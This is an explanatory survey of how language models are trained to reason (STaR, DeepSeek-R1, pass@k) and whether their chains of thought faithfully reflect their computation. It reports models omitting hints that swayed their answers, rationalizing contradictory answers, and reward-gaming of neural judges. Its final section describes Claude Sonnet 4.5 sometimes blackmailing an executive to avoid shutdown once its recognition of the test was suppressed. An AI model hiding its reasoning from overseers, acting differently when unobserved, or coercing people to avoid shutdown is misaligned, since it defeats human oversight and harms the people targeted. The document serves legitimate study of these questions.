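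### STaR step by step

The method works as follows:

1. Put about ten worked examples in the prompt and have the model write steps and an answer for every question in the training set.
2. Compare each answer with the known one, and discard every chain that ended in a wrong answer.
3. For the questions the model got wrong, show it the correct answer as a hint and have it write steps again. Keep the steps that now end in that answer, but delete the hint.
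4. Train the original model on all the chains that remain.
5. Go back to step 1 with the newly trained model, and stop when scores no longer improve.

Nobody checks the steps themselves. Zelikman and colleagues assumed that chains ending in right answers are generally better than chains ending in wrong ones.

They called the third step rationalization and added it because a model learns nothing from questions it always fails. One question asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the hint marks "grocery cart" as correct. The model then only has to explain why that answer fits. The researchers delete the hint afterward, so the training example looks as if the model had worked the answer out.

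They tested the method on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

| How GPT-J answered | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| examples without steps in the prompt | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| examples with steps in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| after training on answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| after STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| after STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

Prompting for steps barely helped GPT-J on GSM8K, which fits the 2022 results for models of this size. Training it on its own chains that reached the right answer more than tripled its score. The score was still low, and Cobbe and colleagues had reached 20.6% by training a GPT-3 of about the same size on human-written solutions. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J trained this way nearly matched a GPT-3 thirty times larger that other researchers had trained on the answers alone.

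Addition improved the most. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. After 16 rounds of STaR, it got 89.5% right on sums of one to five digits. Without hints, it improved in stages, and generally had to do well at one length before it could solve sums one digit longer.

The method needs some initial success, and GPT-2 could not get started even on addition. It also works less well when lucky guesses are common, because a chain with bad reasoning and a right answer passes the filter. Zelikman and colleagues tried generating answers more randomly to get more correct ones, but this also let through more bad reasoning. On addition, the model's written working drifted into nonsense and its progress stalled.

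STaR is close to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. To raise the expected reward, training adjusts the parameters in the direction

$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)\,\nabla \log p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{r}_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is a question, $y_i$ is its known answer, and $\hat{r}_i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ are the model's steps and answer. Wrong answers contribute nothing, while a right answer makes the whole chain before it more likely, including any irrelevant or mistaken steps. Several later methods use the same loop, according to *Generative Reward Models* (2024).

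### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe it as among the first large-scale uses of reinforcement learning for reasoning. OpenAI published little about its method, but DeepSeek described its own much more fully in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which covers two models. R1-Zero learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, starting from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base. R1, the version for users, was also trained on written solutions.

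DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on problems that a program can mark, such as mathematics questions with a definite answer and programming tasks with test cases. It used a prompt template with instructions to write the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for using the tags. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to judge the reasoning, because models in long training runs find ways to score well with such a judge without doing the task.

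For each question, the model wrote 16 responses. The training method, called Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each response's reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

Training makes a response more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose that all 16 responses use the tags properly and 4 have the right answer. $A_i$ is about +1.73 for the right ones and −0.58 for the wrong ones. Unlike STaR, this method also trains on wrong answers. But if all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

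Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over several solutions raised it to 86.7%. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (February 2025) gives 71.0% instead of 77.9%. The gains were largest on hard problems. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%, while the model solved the easier levels well from early in training.

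R1-Zero's responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The reward did not depend on length, so longer chains presumably became common because they more often ended in right answers. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. At step 8,200, the researchers doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and they report that both length and accuracy jumped as a result. *DeepSeek-R1* is therefore only partly right to describe the longer responses as the model's own adaptation, without external modification. The use of "wait" rose sharply at around the same time, after step 8,000.

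### What pass@k measures

A jump from 15.6% to 77.9% could mean that R1-Zero learned to solve new problems, or that it became more consistent on problems the base model could already solve now and then. An average score can't distinguish between the two. Yue and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

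$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will solve it at least once in 256 attempts with a probability of 92%. In practice, researchers generate $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and estimate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which is the chance that $k$ attempts drawn from the $n$ include a correct one. With one correct attempt out of four, for example, pass@2 is 50%.

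Training can raise the score for one attempt while lowering the score for many. The invented figures below show how.

| Model | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base model | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| after reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of models, on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models usually caught up and passed them when given tens or hundreds. For programming and visual problems, the starting point was usually an instruction-tuned model. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. On the 2024 AIME,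 a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved only one that the starting model had not.

They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model find correct solutions more often but doesn't give it new ways of reasoning. They also measured how well the base model could predict the trained model's solutions to two AIME problems. Those solutions were about as predictable as the more likely of the base model's own solutions. Two problems are very few, but the result fits the rest of the evidence.

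### Doubts about the evidence

Pass@k checks only the final answer, so lucky guesses can inflate scores on the AIME. With only 1,000 possible answers, 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions with correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had at least one valid chain for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and, excluding an ambiguous case, for 5 of 6 on the AIME. Programming tasks showed the same pattern, and guessing is less of a concern there because a program is unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

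However, the manual check may have been too generous. One of the two AIME solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct contains two arithmetic errors. The problem asks how many of 900 residents own all four of certain items. The base model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then uses 805 instead of 905. Its method is sound, but it reaches the correct answer, 73, only because both numbers are 100 too low and the errors cancel when it subtracts. The contest also took place before the release of the Qwen2.5 models used in the experiment, so the base model's training data may have included the problems.

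Long training on a small set of problems may also have contributed to the decline in pass@k. In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-style problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, one attempt | Test problems, one attempt | Test problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
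| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, the model kept improving on its training problems but gained little on the test problems, a sign of overfitting. Most of the decline with 256 attempts also came after step 150. Each step used 128 problems, so by step 450 the model had gone through the training set about 29 times, compared with 1.6 times for R1-Zero. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, Reinforce++ ended about half a point above the base model at 256 attempts on all three sets of problems. That margin may be noise, but it suggests that training need not narrow what a model can solve.

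Distillation gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's solutions beat its base model however many attempts each was allowed, so Yue and colleagues concluded that a stronger teacher can pass on reasoning the student lacked. R1 owes much of its ability to reinforcement learning on a far larger base model, which these experiments did not cover, so they don't settle where the teacher's reasoning came from.

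### Sampling from the base model and reusing its representations

If training mainly makes good solutions more frequent, a better way of sampling from the base model should have a similar effect. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. They left the model's parameters alone and changed the probabilities of whole responses:

$$p_\alpha(x) = \frac{p(x)^\alpha}{\sum_{x'} p(x')^\alpha}, \qquad \alpha > 1$$

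This favours responses that are probable as a whole, whereas greedy decoding considers only the next token. Suppose a model opens with "so" 60% of the time and "first" 40% of the time. After "so", there are six equally likely continuations, and after "first" there is only one. Greedy decoding picks "so", but each response that begins with "so" has a probability of only 10%, while the one that begins with "first" has 40%. With $\alpha = 4$, the "first" response gets about 98% of the total probability.

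Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so Karan and Du repeatedly regenerated parts of a response and kept or rejected the changes according to the model's own probabilities. On mathematics, programming and science questions, the base models scored close to, and sometimes above, versions trained by reinforcement learning. The method chooses a response without using correct answers, so it avoids the main weakness of pass@k, but the model must generate much more text for each answer.

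In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. They found a direction in the base model Llama-3.1-8B, meaning a pattern across the numbers that represent a token inside the model. Adding this pattern to the same kind of numbers in a version distilled from R1 made that version backtrack, but adding it to the base model's did not.

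The base model therefore already had a representation useful for backtracking, but training connected it to a new behaviour. This result fits neither extreme view in the dispute. The experiment covered only backtracking in a distilled model, so it does not show how much of reasoning in general came from existing representations.

### Evidence from longer training

Yue and colleagues left open whether more reinforcement learning would change their result. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia reported that it can. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 and trained it for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles, science questions and programming as well as mathematics. They kept the model from drifting too far from a reference copy, and periodically replaced that copy with the current model so that learning could continue.

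On some tasks, mostly logic puzzles, the trained model succeeded where the starting model failed in every sampled attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On several mathematics benchmarks, however, pass@k stayed flat or fell, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments.

Differences between the two studies could explain the disagreement. Yue and colleagues mostly tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, so the base models had many partial skills to draw on. *ProRL* included puzzles in formats that the starting model had probably seen much less often, and its training was longer and more varied. But its starting model had already learned from R1's solutions, so the study shows what reinforcement learning can add to a small reasoning model, but not what it can add to a base model.

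The dispute was still going in June 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) appeared with a title that contradicts Yue and colleagues' almost word for word. A curriculum orders the training problems, usually from easy to hard. This should help because a model that never solves a hard problem gets no useful reward from it, but training on easier ones may raise its success rate enough for learning to begin. GPT-J's addition improved this way under STaR, one digit at a time.

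The distinction between new abilities and those the base model already had may also be less sharp than it seems. Suppose a base model gets each step of a problem right half the time. It will solve a ten-step problem about once in 1,000 attempts, so it will probably succeed under pass@1024, which allows 1,024 attempts. It will solve a thirty-step problem about once in a billion attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will solve the longer problem 21% of the time. The base model could already do each step some of the time, but sampling from it would not have produced the whole solution in any practical number of attempts.

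Yue and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence about training runs of moderate length on familiar kinds of problems, but weak evidence of a permanent limit. For someone who wants to know what a released model can do, this distinction matters less than the success rate, since few users will read 1,000 attempts to find the correct one.

### What remains of the prompting method

DeepSeek advises users of R1 to describe the problem directly and specify the output format, without solved examples, because few-shot prompts consistently lowered its scores. This reverses the 2022 advice to include them. A reasoning model has already learned a way to approach problems, and a few short worked examples may lead it to use a worse one.

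In 2022, an instruction to think step by step quadrupled InstructGPT's score on GSM8K. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested the same instruction on several commercial models, asking them difficult science questions many times with and without it. Models without reasoning training usually improved a little on average, but their answers became more variable, and some missed questions they had answered correctly without the instruction. Many of these models already wrote out steps without being asked, so the instruction changed little. Reasoning models gained little or no accuracy and took noticeably longer to answer.

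The steps may still matter even though prompting for them now helps less, since current models usually write them whether or not they are told to. Prompting for steps can still help with base models or when a user has turned a model's reasoning off.

The training methods also still use prompting. STaR begins with ten worked examples. R1-Zero's template instructs the model to reason before answering, much like Kojima and colleagues' sentence, and one of Yue and colleagues' prompts includes the instruction to "reason step by step". The model produces its first correct chains in response to these prompts, and training then makes such chains more likely.

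### Text that training has selected

In 2022, "emergent" referred to abilities that appear only in larger models. DeepSeek's researchers use the word for habits that appeared in one model, R1-Zero, during training, such as checking its own work. OpenAI had not rewarded the original GPT-3 for chains of thought that led to right answers, whereas DeepSeek's reward favoured any text that did, so the training selected these habits, though they may have surprised the researchers.

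*DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that V3-Base's pretraining data included a great deal of mathematics and code, along with web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. It says this data allowed the base model to produce plausible solutions that reinforcement learning could pick out and improve. This is close to Yue and colleagues' view.

For R1, DeepSeek shaped the text much more directly. R1-Zero's chains were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The researchers collected thousands of its correct solutions, had people and a language model rewrite them in a conversational style, and trained V3-Base on the results. They then added a reward for the share of words in the right language. For the next stage, they kept only solutions with correct answers and threw out chains with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.

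| Model | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 46.6% |
| R1-Dev1 | V3-Base trained on rewritten solutions | 59.0% | 71.7% |
| R1-Dev2 | reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| R1-Dev3 | supervised training on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| R1 | reinforcement learning on reasoning and general tasks | 79.8% | 83.3% |

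The final model, R1, is easier to read and follows instructions much better than R1-Zero, but it scored lower on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%) and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%). In a separate test on a smaller model, the language reward kept the chains in one language but slightly lowered programming scores, so the most readable chain of thought does not always give the best results.

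Some of the selection was based only on how the text would come across to users. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 writes "I" more often because DeepSeek thought users would find a first-person account more engaging. The company warns that this style may lead people to trust the model more than they should, and that R1's vivid reasoning patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". The people who edited R1's training examples are partly responsible for its wording when it writes that it is puzzled or wants to check something.

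## How well the text reflects the model's reasoning

People edited some of the examples that R1 learned from, so its chains of thought may not describe how it reaches its answers. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, call a chain of thought faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", a definition from earlier work by Jacovi and Goldberg. Nobody can apply this definition directly, because nobody has a full description of that process for a large model. Researchers test narrower questions instead:

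- Dependence: does the answer change when the text changes?
- Omission: did something influence the answer without appearing in the text?
- Meaning: do the words play the part in the model's computation that a reader would expect?

The same chain of thought can do well on one test and badly on another. For example, a model may need every line of its arithmetic to reach an answer and still not mention that the user suggested that answer.

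### Whether the answer depends on the text

Lanham and colleagues, nearly all at Anthropic, tested a 175-billion-parameter model tuned to be a dialogue assistant. It wrote 100 chains of thought for each question in eight multiple-choice benchmarks, with an average of four sentences per chain. The researchers then altered the chains in three ways:

1. They cut the chain off after each sentence and had the model answer from what was left.
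2. They had another model put a mistake into one sentence, and the tested model continued from there.
3. They had a model reword the beginning of the chain without seeing the question, and the tested model again continued.

In one question, 30% of a population own at least one TV, and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. When the researchers' altered sentence gave 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. The question still gave the right figure, so the wrong answer came from the text. (The paper uses this as an example of the model picking the closest option, although 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%.)

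The table gives the results by benchmark. The last two columns range from 0 (the change never affected the answer) to 1 (it always did).

| Benchmark | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps | Effect of cutting the text | Effect of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exams) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
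| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On AQuA, writing out the full chain changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. On the three science benchmarks, it did so less than 10% of the time, so most of that text was post-hoc, written after the model had settled on its answer. On LogiQA, the text often changed answers but barely improved accuracy, and on HellaSwag it reduced accuracy.

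Rewording the chains hardly affected accuracy, which is evidence against the model encoding useful hidden information in its choice of words. Replacing the chains with dots removed the benefit, as in Wei and colleagues' experiment.

Lanham and colleagues compared the answers that models of different sizes gave with and without a chain of thought. On seven of the eight benchmarks, the 175-billion-parameter model changed its answer less often than the 13-billion-parameter model. On six benchmarks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer most often, probably because smaller models could not make good use of the chain of thought. On addition problems, larger models depended less on the chain of thought, and every model depended on it more when there were more numbers to add, so dependence reflects how hard a problem is for a particular model.

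Lanham and colleagues suggest choosing a less capable model when faithful reasoning matters. That advice rests on the doubtful assumption that text is less faithful when the answer doesn't depend on it. A large model may add 264 and 964 correctly in one pass and then write out a sound method that resembles the one it used. They acknowledge that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that less dependence on the text did not mean less faithful text. When the model already strongly favoured one option, its answers mostly stayed the same with and without steps, but unfaithful text was more common when its initial preference was weak.

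Reasoning models write long chains of thought, and much of that text makes little difference to the answer. The July 2026 Quanta Magazine essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a study of open reasoning models in which between 30% and 60% of the steps had minimal effect on answers to math questions. Removing half of them barely lowered the scores. This is partly expected, since a check that confirms a correct result leaves the answer unchanged.

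### What the text leaves out

A prompt can influence a model's answer without the chain of thought mentioning that influence. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models few-shot prompts that favoured a particular answer, and found that the models sometimes followed the bias. According to Lanham and colleagues' summary, the chains of thought gave other reasons for the answer and did not mention the biasing examples.

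Many later tests use a hint in the question itself:

1. Ask the question and record the model's answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that favours a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A".
3. Take the cases where the model switches to the hinted option, and check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often reasoning models disclose such hints. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* reports rates of 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, falling to 29% and 20% on potentially harmful prompts. Both models also disclosed hints less often on more complex questions, although Lanham and colleagues had found that answers depend more on the text when problems are harder. The studies used different models, but their results are compatible, because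 a model can rely heavily on what it writes and still omit why it favoured one option.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts text into a model's reasoning, rather than the question, to test whether the model discloses the text's influence. One inserted passage tells the model to leave Einstein out of its answer because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name, and another gives hatred of humans as the reason. As the title indicates, these passages influence the models' answers, but the models do not disclose this.

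Hints and inserted passages are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for omissions with ordinary questions. They asked models to make the same comparison in both directions. For example, they asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, and in the response they print, it reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. They then asked whether the salt flat is south of the river. The same reasoning leads to yes, but the model answered no in 126 of 200 attempts, arguing that "south of" has little meaning for places on different continents.

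They tested 15 tuned models and one base model on 4,834 such pairs, with ten responses to each question. A pair counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to similar questions leaned towards yes or no by at least 5%.
- It did worse on the question whose correct answer went against that lean.

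The last two conditions help to exclude random mistakes. The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode. With a much larger token budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradicted itself slightly more often, partly because it invented facts for questions it had declined to answer with the smaller budget.

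Arcuschin and colleagues interpret these contradictions as rationalization, in which a bias towards yes or no determines the answer and the text then justifies it. They found signs of this bias inside the models before any reasoning began. Changing the order of the question might also change which facts the model recalls. This could explain many of the pairs, because in about half of them the model contradicted itself only about facts, such as a film's release date. It can't explain the about 18% of pairs where the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed.

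The lowest rates are hard to interpret because some questions may still be ambiguous. Earlier versions of the study reported rates between 3.2% and 19.6%, before the researchers removed more of the ambiguous questions, and they estimate that about 2% ambiguity remains. Contradictions are rarer than that in R1 and in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mode, so badly posed questions could account for all of them. The result for GPT-4o-mini is much harder to explain this way.

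A chain of thought can also refer to work that it does not contain. On a problem from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every positive integer $n$ for which $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$ has a solution in positive integers. It tried one set of numbers for $n = 2$ without success, then cited a "careful examination of the constraints" and concluded that only $n = 1$ works. The conclusion is correct, but the text contains no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model judged this step invalid. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) treats breaks in logic and post-hoc reasoning as different kinds of unfaithfulness, since a model may make a logical break without having settled on an answer beforehand. In all three pairs of models that Arcuschin and colleagues compared on the Putnam, the reasoning model took fewer of these shortcuts than the ordinary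 model.

### What an unmentioned hint proves

When a hint in the prompt names an answer option, a model can copy the letter in a single forward pass without writing anything down. A model that uses such a hint without mentioning it has left out a cause of its answer. This doesn't show that it could also leave out a long calculation, which may need more sequential steps than one pass allows.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint tests mistake incomplete text for unfaithful text. A transformer spreads its computation over many layers and thousands of numbers, so any account of it in a few sentences must omit some of it. They repeated the hint test on three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When a hint changed the answer, the text left it out at least 80% of the time. They then used other methods to examine the chains of thought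 that had failed the test.

One test replaced the whole chain with three dots. This changed the answer in over 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. Another test trained the model to forget one step at a time. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the testable chains contained a step that changed the model's direct answer when forgotten. These methods measure whether the chain or its content matters to the answer, so they don't contradict the finding that the chains omitted the hint. But they show that not every chain that fails a hint test should be called "unfaithful".

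Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 responses per question to see whether more responses would produce a mention of the hint. With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B mentioned it in at least one of 16 responses for nearly 90% of questions, while the other two models stayed below 50%. When the hint was in the prompt's metadata or marked by black squares, generating more responses hardly raised this share for any model.

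The 90% figure shows that a model can mention the hint, much as pass@k shows that it can sometimes solve a problem, but not that it usually will. If each response had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 responses would mention it 89% of the time. A person who read only one response would usually miss the hint's influence.

Their strongest evidence comes from separating a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the chain of thought. Some of the effect went through the chain of thought even when the text never mentioned the hint. For example, a hint for option B might lead a model to write arguments for B and then choose B because of them. The reader would see arguments that did affect the answer, but not why the model wrote them.

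### Whether the words mean what they seem to

A model's answer can depend on the presence of text without depending on what the text means. This is hard to test in natural language, because readers may disagree about whether a paragraph describes a valid step. For *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) therefore trained small transformers to find a path through a maze using written steps that a program could check.

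The steps came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. For each square $n$, it calculates

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of moves from the start and $h(n)$ is the distance to the goal, ignoring walls. It always explores the square with the lowest $f$ next. Suppose the start is in column 1, row 3, and the goal is in column 2, row 5. From the start, one move up gives $g = 1$ and $h = 2$, so $f$ is 3. A move left gives $g = 1$ and $h = 4$, so $f$ is 5, and the algorithm tries the upper square first. Each line of the written search, called a trace, records one operation with the square's position and these two numbers.

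Valmeekam and colleagues trained networks with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes each. They included the correct solution to every maze, but paired it with that maze's correct trace for some networks and with a trace from a different maze for others.

| Training mazes | Trace in training | Solved, same type of maze | Solved, caves made by a random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
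| corridors without loops | none | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| corridors without loops | correct | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| corridors without loops | from another maze | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| randomly placed walls | correct | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| randomly placed walls | from another maze | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The networks trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid search of the maze they were given, but they matched or beat those trained on correct traces in these tests. A trace unrelated to the maze can't contain its solution. The networks may have learned to use the extra tokens for computation, as Pfau and colleagues' network did with dots, or the traces may have helped training in some other way. In either case, the text was not a record of how the network found the path.

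Even networks trained on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid trace and still solved the maze. In the corridor mazes, 97.7% of correct solutions followed a valid trace, but in a separate experiment with harder mazes the share was only 51.8%. Valmeekam and colleagues take this to mean that the network had learned the style of the algorithm without its mechanism. But one bad operation makes a whole trace invalid under their test, so a network could carry out nearly every operation correctly and still get a low score. The hardest mazes needed traces of 4,000 tokens or more, which is about 800 operations at five tokens each. At 99.9% accuracy per operation, only 45% of traces that long would be free of errors.

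More worryingly, reinforcement learning can make a model's traces less valid while improving its answers. Valmeekam and colleagues took the network trained on random walls and correct traces and rewarded it for correct solutions, using the same method as DeepSeek. The share of these mazes it solved rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The corridor network's traces stayed valid, so this decline is not inevitable, but a reward for correct answers does nothing to prevent it.

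Trace length was also an unreliable sign of difficulty. For the corridor network, the rank correlation between trace length and maze difficulty was 0.98 on the type of maze it had trained on, but 0.02 on mazes with random walls.

These experiments show that text can help a network without meaning what it appears to mean. They are weaker evidence about large language models, which learn from text that people wrote to convey meaning. In the question about TVs, changing 24% to 20% led the model to calculate 6%, as a reader would have. Wang and colleagues' 2022 experiments also found that examples helped much less when their objects and numbers were irrelevant. However, Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar maze results when they trained an existing 8-billion-parameter language model, though they warn that its unknown pretraining data complicates the test.

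Some parts of a chain of thought may also deserve more trust than others. Yang and colleagues found that prompted models tended to take words for sequence and action, such as "before" and "add", from the examples in the prompt, and numbers in arithmetic problems from the question. A "therefore" may be little more than imitation, but a reader can check whether the right numbers appear and whether the sums are correct.

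### Two readings of the evidence

In a summary of current knowledge for Quanta Magazine, Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, said that reasoning models do better because they write chains of thought, that the text may not be faithful to what happens inside the model, and that much of it isn't useful and can be removed. Researchers disagree mainly about what to conclude from the last two points.

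Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group ran the maze experiments, compares the text to mumbling to jog one's memory. On this account, the words make the right answer easier to retrieve, and it matters little whether they describe a valid argument. His group's position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), argues that a consistent pattern in the training data, rather than the meaning of the tokens, may help a model. This account fits the swapped traces and the successful experiments with dots. It explains the TV question less well, because changing one number there led the model to a different result.

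Discussing a proof that one of OpenAI's models produced in 2026, the company's Sébastien Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would" and that anyone could read the chain of thought. But OpenAI released a rewritten summary, which two experts had prepared with the help of another model, so outsiders can't use it to check how closely the original text followed the model's computation. They can check the proof, but checking it reveals little about faithfulness, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it.

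A more modest defence allows that the text may be an incomplete record. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a 2024 argument by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist that critics overstate what unfaithfulness means for AI safety, because other ways of explaining a model have similar problems and express less. Zaman and Srivastava were answering an earlier version of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a position paper by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). Even this paper recommends keeping the text for communication and monitoring, though it objects to treating the text as an explanation without further checks.

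The modest defence has better support. Text that contains intermediate results can be informative even if it leaves out a hint or a bias, and a contradiction or false step in it is a good reason to distrust the answer. A plausible chain of thought is a much weaker reason to trust the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash's arguments about the river and the salt flat each sound reasonable, and a user who asked only the second question could not tell that the model had reasoned differently about the first.

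### Reasoning that the model does not write

Researchers use all these tests to infer what happens inside a model from its behaviour or from changes to its text or training. Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal numbers directly. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which looks for internal patterns that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so.

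Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a pattern makes the model more likely to write, now or later. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the numbers that represent token $t$ at layer $\ell$. The researchers measured how a small change to them would affect the final layer at that token and all later ones, and averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

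Applying $J_\ell$ to the activations at some point in the network, then using the model's usual final step to get token probabilities, gives a ranked list of words. The averaging picks out what a pattern of activations generally leads the model to write, not just its effect in one sentence.

In one example from Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens detects it partway through the network. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. In another test, they told the model to work out $3^2 - 2$ in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", while the model wrote only the sentence.

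These patterns seem to matter most for tasks that need intermediate steps. When the researchers removed the most active ones throughout the text, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero.

Unwritten patterns can also affect how a model behaves. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a staged scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Using the lens, researchers found "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything, and the model did not blackmail anyone. When they suppressed such patterns, it sometimes did. The model's apparent recognition that the scenario was staged therefore contributed to its behaviour, and someone reading only the output could have missed it.

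This supports the claim that written reasoning is incomplete. It is also evidence that the model's computation is related to the meanings of words, since replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer as a reader would predict. But these experiments mostly concern steps the model doesn't write down, so they don't measure how faithful an ordinary chain of thought is.

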